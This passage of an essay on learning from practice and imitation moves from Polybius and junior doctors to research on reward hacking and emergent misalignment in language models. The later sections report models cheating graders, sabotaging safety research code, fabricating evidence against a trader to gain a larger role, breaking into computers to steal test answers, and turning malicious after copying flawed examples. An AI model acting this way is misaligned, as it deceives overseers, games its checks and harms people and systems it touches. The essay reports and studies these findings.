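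Polybius recommended learning from books, but he also thought that historians needed practical experience. He complained that Timaeus, an earlier historian, had spent nearly fifty years in Athens among books and knew nothing of war. A reader can avoid Regulus's mistake only if the writer understood it, and Polybius doubted that anyone could understand a battle without having seen one. If he was right, readers can do without experience of their own only because writers had some. Moore thinks that Polybius never claims the Roman way is the only one, or necessarily recommends it, given how much suffering it involved.

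Vivid lessons also don't last unless people pass them on. Polybius says that the Gauls who had lived through a terrible war with Rome kept the peace for the rest of their lives. The next generation, which had not seen that war, started another. The Romans remembered better, though not always. Polybius complained that even after a storm had destroyed one of their fleets, they still insisted on sailing in any season.

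Moore notes that Polybius writes as if all Romans learned a lesson that only some of them did. This hides the fact that the sailors who drowned in the storm learned nothing, and any benefit went to crews who sailed later. A vivid lesson may also be a poor one, since heart surgeons in Massachusetts seemed to learn more from deaths among their colleagues' patients than from deaths among their own.

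### Who pays for practice?

The junior's early mistakes harm families, few of whom will benefit from what she learns. If she tells a man too bluntly that his wife is dying, she may handle the conversation better with the next husband, but she cannot redo it with the first.

Nobody can avoid this harm completely, because a profession without beginners soon has no experts, but it can be kept small. Suppose the usual way of beginning these conversations helps 80 percent of families cope. The junior has thought of a new opening, which is equally likely to help 90 percent or only 60 percent. She tries it with 20 families. If it is worse, about four fewer of them will cope. If it is better, about two more will, and so will about 100 more of the next 1,000 families. Counting all the families, trying it is clearly better. But if it is worse, those four families will have been harmed for information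 that helps only other people.

She can reduce the harm by deciding in advance when to stop. Suppose she gives up the new opening if at least three of the first five families cope badly. She would then abandon a good opening less than 1 percent of the time and catch a bad one this early about 32 percent of the time. Stopping after fewer bad outcomes would protect more families, but she would also abandon good openings more often.

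Machines can try new things on a much larger scale. A reinforcement learning program sometimes tries an action that does not look best so far, to find out what it does, which engineers call *exploration*. A doctor who has 100 of these conversations a year and tries something new in 1 percent of them affects one family a year, while a language model that has a million a day and explores at the same rate affects 10,000 people a day. Those people may not know that the model is trying something new, whereas a patient can at least ask a young doctor whether she has done this before.

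Engineers can limit a learner's exploration. The simplest way is to list actions it may never try and have a separate program block them. Engineers can also cap the average harm the learner may cause while it practices, but that average can stay low even if the learner causes a rare disaster. A learner that does 100 units of harm once in 1,000 tasks, and none otherwise, averages only 0.1 units per task. It is usually better to let a learner explore freely only where someone can repair its mistakes, and to allow almost no exploration elsewhere.

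Limits also have a drawback, because the learner finds out nothing about the actions they rule out. The junior loses nothing by never lying to a family, since she can learn that she shouldn't without doing it. But if she is never blunter than the senior, she won't find out whether some families would have preferred more bluntness.

A supervised learner still tries things, with somebody there to limit the damage. The family suffers less from the learner's mistakes, but supervision takes up the supervisor's time, so hospitals are tempted to do without it.

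A simulation involves no real family. An actor plays the daughter, and if the junior handles her badly, they stop and start again. In the *Laws*, Plato similarly proposes, perhaps only half seriously, that a city test people's characters at drinking parties run by a sober supervisor. It is safer to find out that a man is dishonest at a party than after going into business with him.

Besides teaching the junior things that don't carry over to real families, a simulation could teach her a bad habit. If her teachers mark her down whenever the actor cries, she may learn to be so vague that the actor doesn't understand the news is bad. No real family suffers during the simulation, but the next family she talks to will suffer if she is just as vague with them.

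### Cheating where nobody gets hurt

Developers have this problem when they train language models to write programs. The model practices in a closed test environment, where another program scores its work. Sometimes the model finds a way to get full marks without solving the task. This cheating is a form of reward hacking, and at that point it harms nobody.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that such cheating can affect a model's behavior elsewhere. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training text. The model then practiced on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that the researchers knew it could cheat on. Once it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated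 to passing programming tasks. For example, it cooperated with people who had malicious aims, and when the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12 percent of the time.

Three remedies worked: preventing the model from cheating, giving it more varied safety training, and telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in this task, a method called *inoculation prompting*. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost every time it could, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

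This third remedy suggests that the act alone did not cause the damage, since the same cheating had different effects depending on how the instructions described it. People draw a similar distinction when they don't worry that bluffing at poker will turn a child into a liar. Aristotle also distinguished doing a just act from doing it as a just person would.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with a different model, Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat behaved worse in other situations, but with inoculation prompting they misbehaved about as little as models that had never cheated.

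Jose and Stastny then asked whether reading could provide the same protection. Before the practice began, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model seemed to accept this, and spoke well of cheating even when someone argued against it. But after practicing cheating, it behaved worse than models that had not read the documents. Its runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Part of the gap existed before the model practiced, mainly on one of the tests, but the result held when they left that test out.

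Other documents did change what the model learned from practice. When Jose and Stastny used documents that associated cheating with judging acts by their consequences, models that later learned to cheat gave more answers based on consequences to moral questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association but, at least in this quantity, can't undo an old one. The model had presumably already learned from its original training text to associate cheating with bad character.

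If this is right, a model that cheats becomes worse partly because of what people have written about cheats. This is also a warning for anyone who teaches by lecture, because the junior may be able to explain perfectly why a small untruth is harmless in a training exercise and still come away more willing to lie.

### How far does the damage spread?

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, found much less of it when they repeated Anthropic's experiment with four models that anyone can download. In their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models often learned to cheat, but their behavior elsewhere varied widely. In one test, a model working for a trading firm can invent evidence that a human trader broke the rules, and the firm will expand the model's role if one more trader is caught. After reading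 documents about cheating and then practicing it, two copies of the smallest model invented evidence in 65 and 39 percent of trials, and two copies of a larger model did so in 25 and 15 percent. In another version of the experiment, the largest model's overall behavior improved.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found almost no wider misbehavior in two large models that had learned to cheat by trial and error, without being told how. To try to make things worse, they told a model in training that cheating would be terrible and evil, while still rewarding it for cheating. The model cheated anyway and behaved no worse elsewhere. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models picked up a set of tricks rather than a bad character, though they can't rule out that more training would have had a different effect.

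In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a more powerful model, a large one from Anthropic, on 80 of the company's real training environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model went further and attacked other organizations' computers to steal the answers to a test, even after describing those computers as real. Before this training, the model never did anything like this. The researchers tentatively conclude that cheating in training may have contributed to real incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into computer systems.

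The same model behaved well in tests that did not appear to be graded. It was more like a student who would do almost anything for a grade but otherwise behaves well than like Plato's unjust person, whose judgment is spoiled in general. This also makes the damage hard to find. Anthropic admits that it missed such severe misbehavior in its own models in its checks before release, and says it is now fixing or removing training environments that reward misconduct.

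### Copying bad examples

Watching isn't safe either, because copying can corrupt models too. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to copy about 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of the examples mentioned either. It had never practiced any of this or been rewarded for it.

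Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice about health, law, money and car repair. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained to copy bad advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank. Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also compared copying with practice. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving bad advice, and these models became corrupt too, although nobody had shown them a bad answer. Models that had never had safety training became much worse than others when they practiced, but about equally bad when they copied. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that practices learns from its own answers, so what it was like to begin with matters more. If the same is true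 of people, a good upbringing protects better against temptation than against copying bad company, but two kinds of model are little evidence for that.

Learning from one's own false answers may also do less harm than learning from another's. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained the language model GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer falsely. When they later repeated the instruction and asked about other things, the model gave bad answers about 12 percent of the time if it had been trained on its own false answers, and about 22 percent if those answers had come from another model. The advantage did not appear in every model they tested.

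What the learner takes from a bad example also depends on why someone asked for it. Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same flawed programs, but with requests explaining that a teacher needed them for a class. Those models seemed fine. Dubiński and colleagues later found that the explanation had worked less well than it appeared. When they worded ordinary questions like the teacher's requests, GPT-4.1 gave bad answers 7 percent of the time.

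Reform has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to make a corrupted model behave well again on the usual tests, which seems to count against the idea that early injustice does permanent damage. But after Dubiński and colleagues gave corrupted models 10,000 good examples, bad answers were still about ten times as common when a question looked like the original programming tasks, though even then they were fewer than one in 200. In another experiment, a model copied a mix of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish dishes, which made up a fifth of the total. It gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 9 percent of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were bad.

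Plato's judge watches wrongdoing for years without becoming a wrongdoer, while models that copy wrongdoing learn to do wrong. One reason is that behavior cloning can't separate watching from imitating. A judge who watches a thief can learn what thieves do and resolve never to do it, but a program that clones the thief can only become more likely to steal. Plato worried about imitation for the same reason, warning earlier in the *Republic* that imitation continued from youth becomes habit and second nature.

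Models can nevertheless learn a lot about villains without behaving like them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that models that behaved well contained patterns of activity associated with evil characters. When they artificially strengthened one of these patterns in a model that had answered almost every question decently, 62 percent of its answers became bad. The model had evidently learned about such characters in its earlier training, probably from stories and web pages.

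Vetter and colleagues then trained models on 1,000 human-written texts of the kind that activate these patterns, such as descriptions of fictional villains. This did not reliably corrupt the models. In the worst case, about 5 percent of answers were bad, and a third of all answers made no sense. But when another model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same texts, models trained on those gave bad answers up to 10 percent of the time, and nearly all their answers made sense.

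The experiment does not quite show that reading about villains is harmless while answering like one is harmful, because the human-written texts also appeared as replies to questions, although they did not read much like replies. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the format or the machine's phrasing made the difference. They suggest that the new examples attached a bad character the models already knew to the role of assistant, rather than teaching them a new one.

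Doing wrong knowingly may be worse than making a mistake. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) argues that training a model against its own beliefs can corrupt it. If so, a clumsy sentence that the junior believed would help is less of a risk to her than a smooth one that she knew was false. A supervisor who has to let one of them pass should choose the clumsy one.
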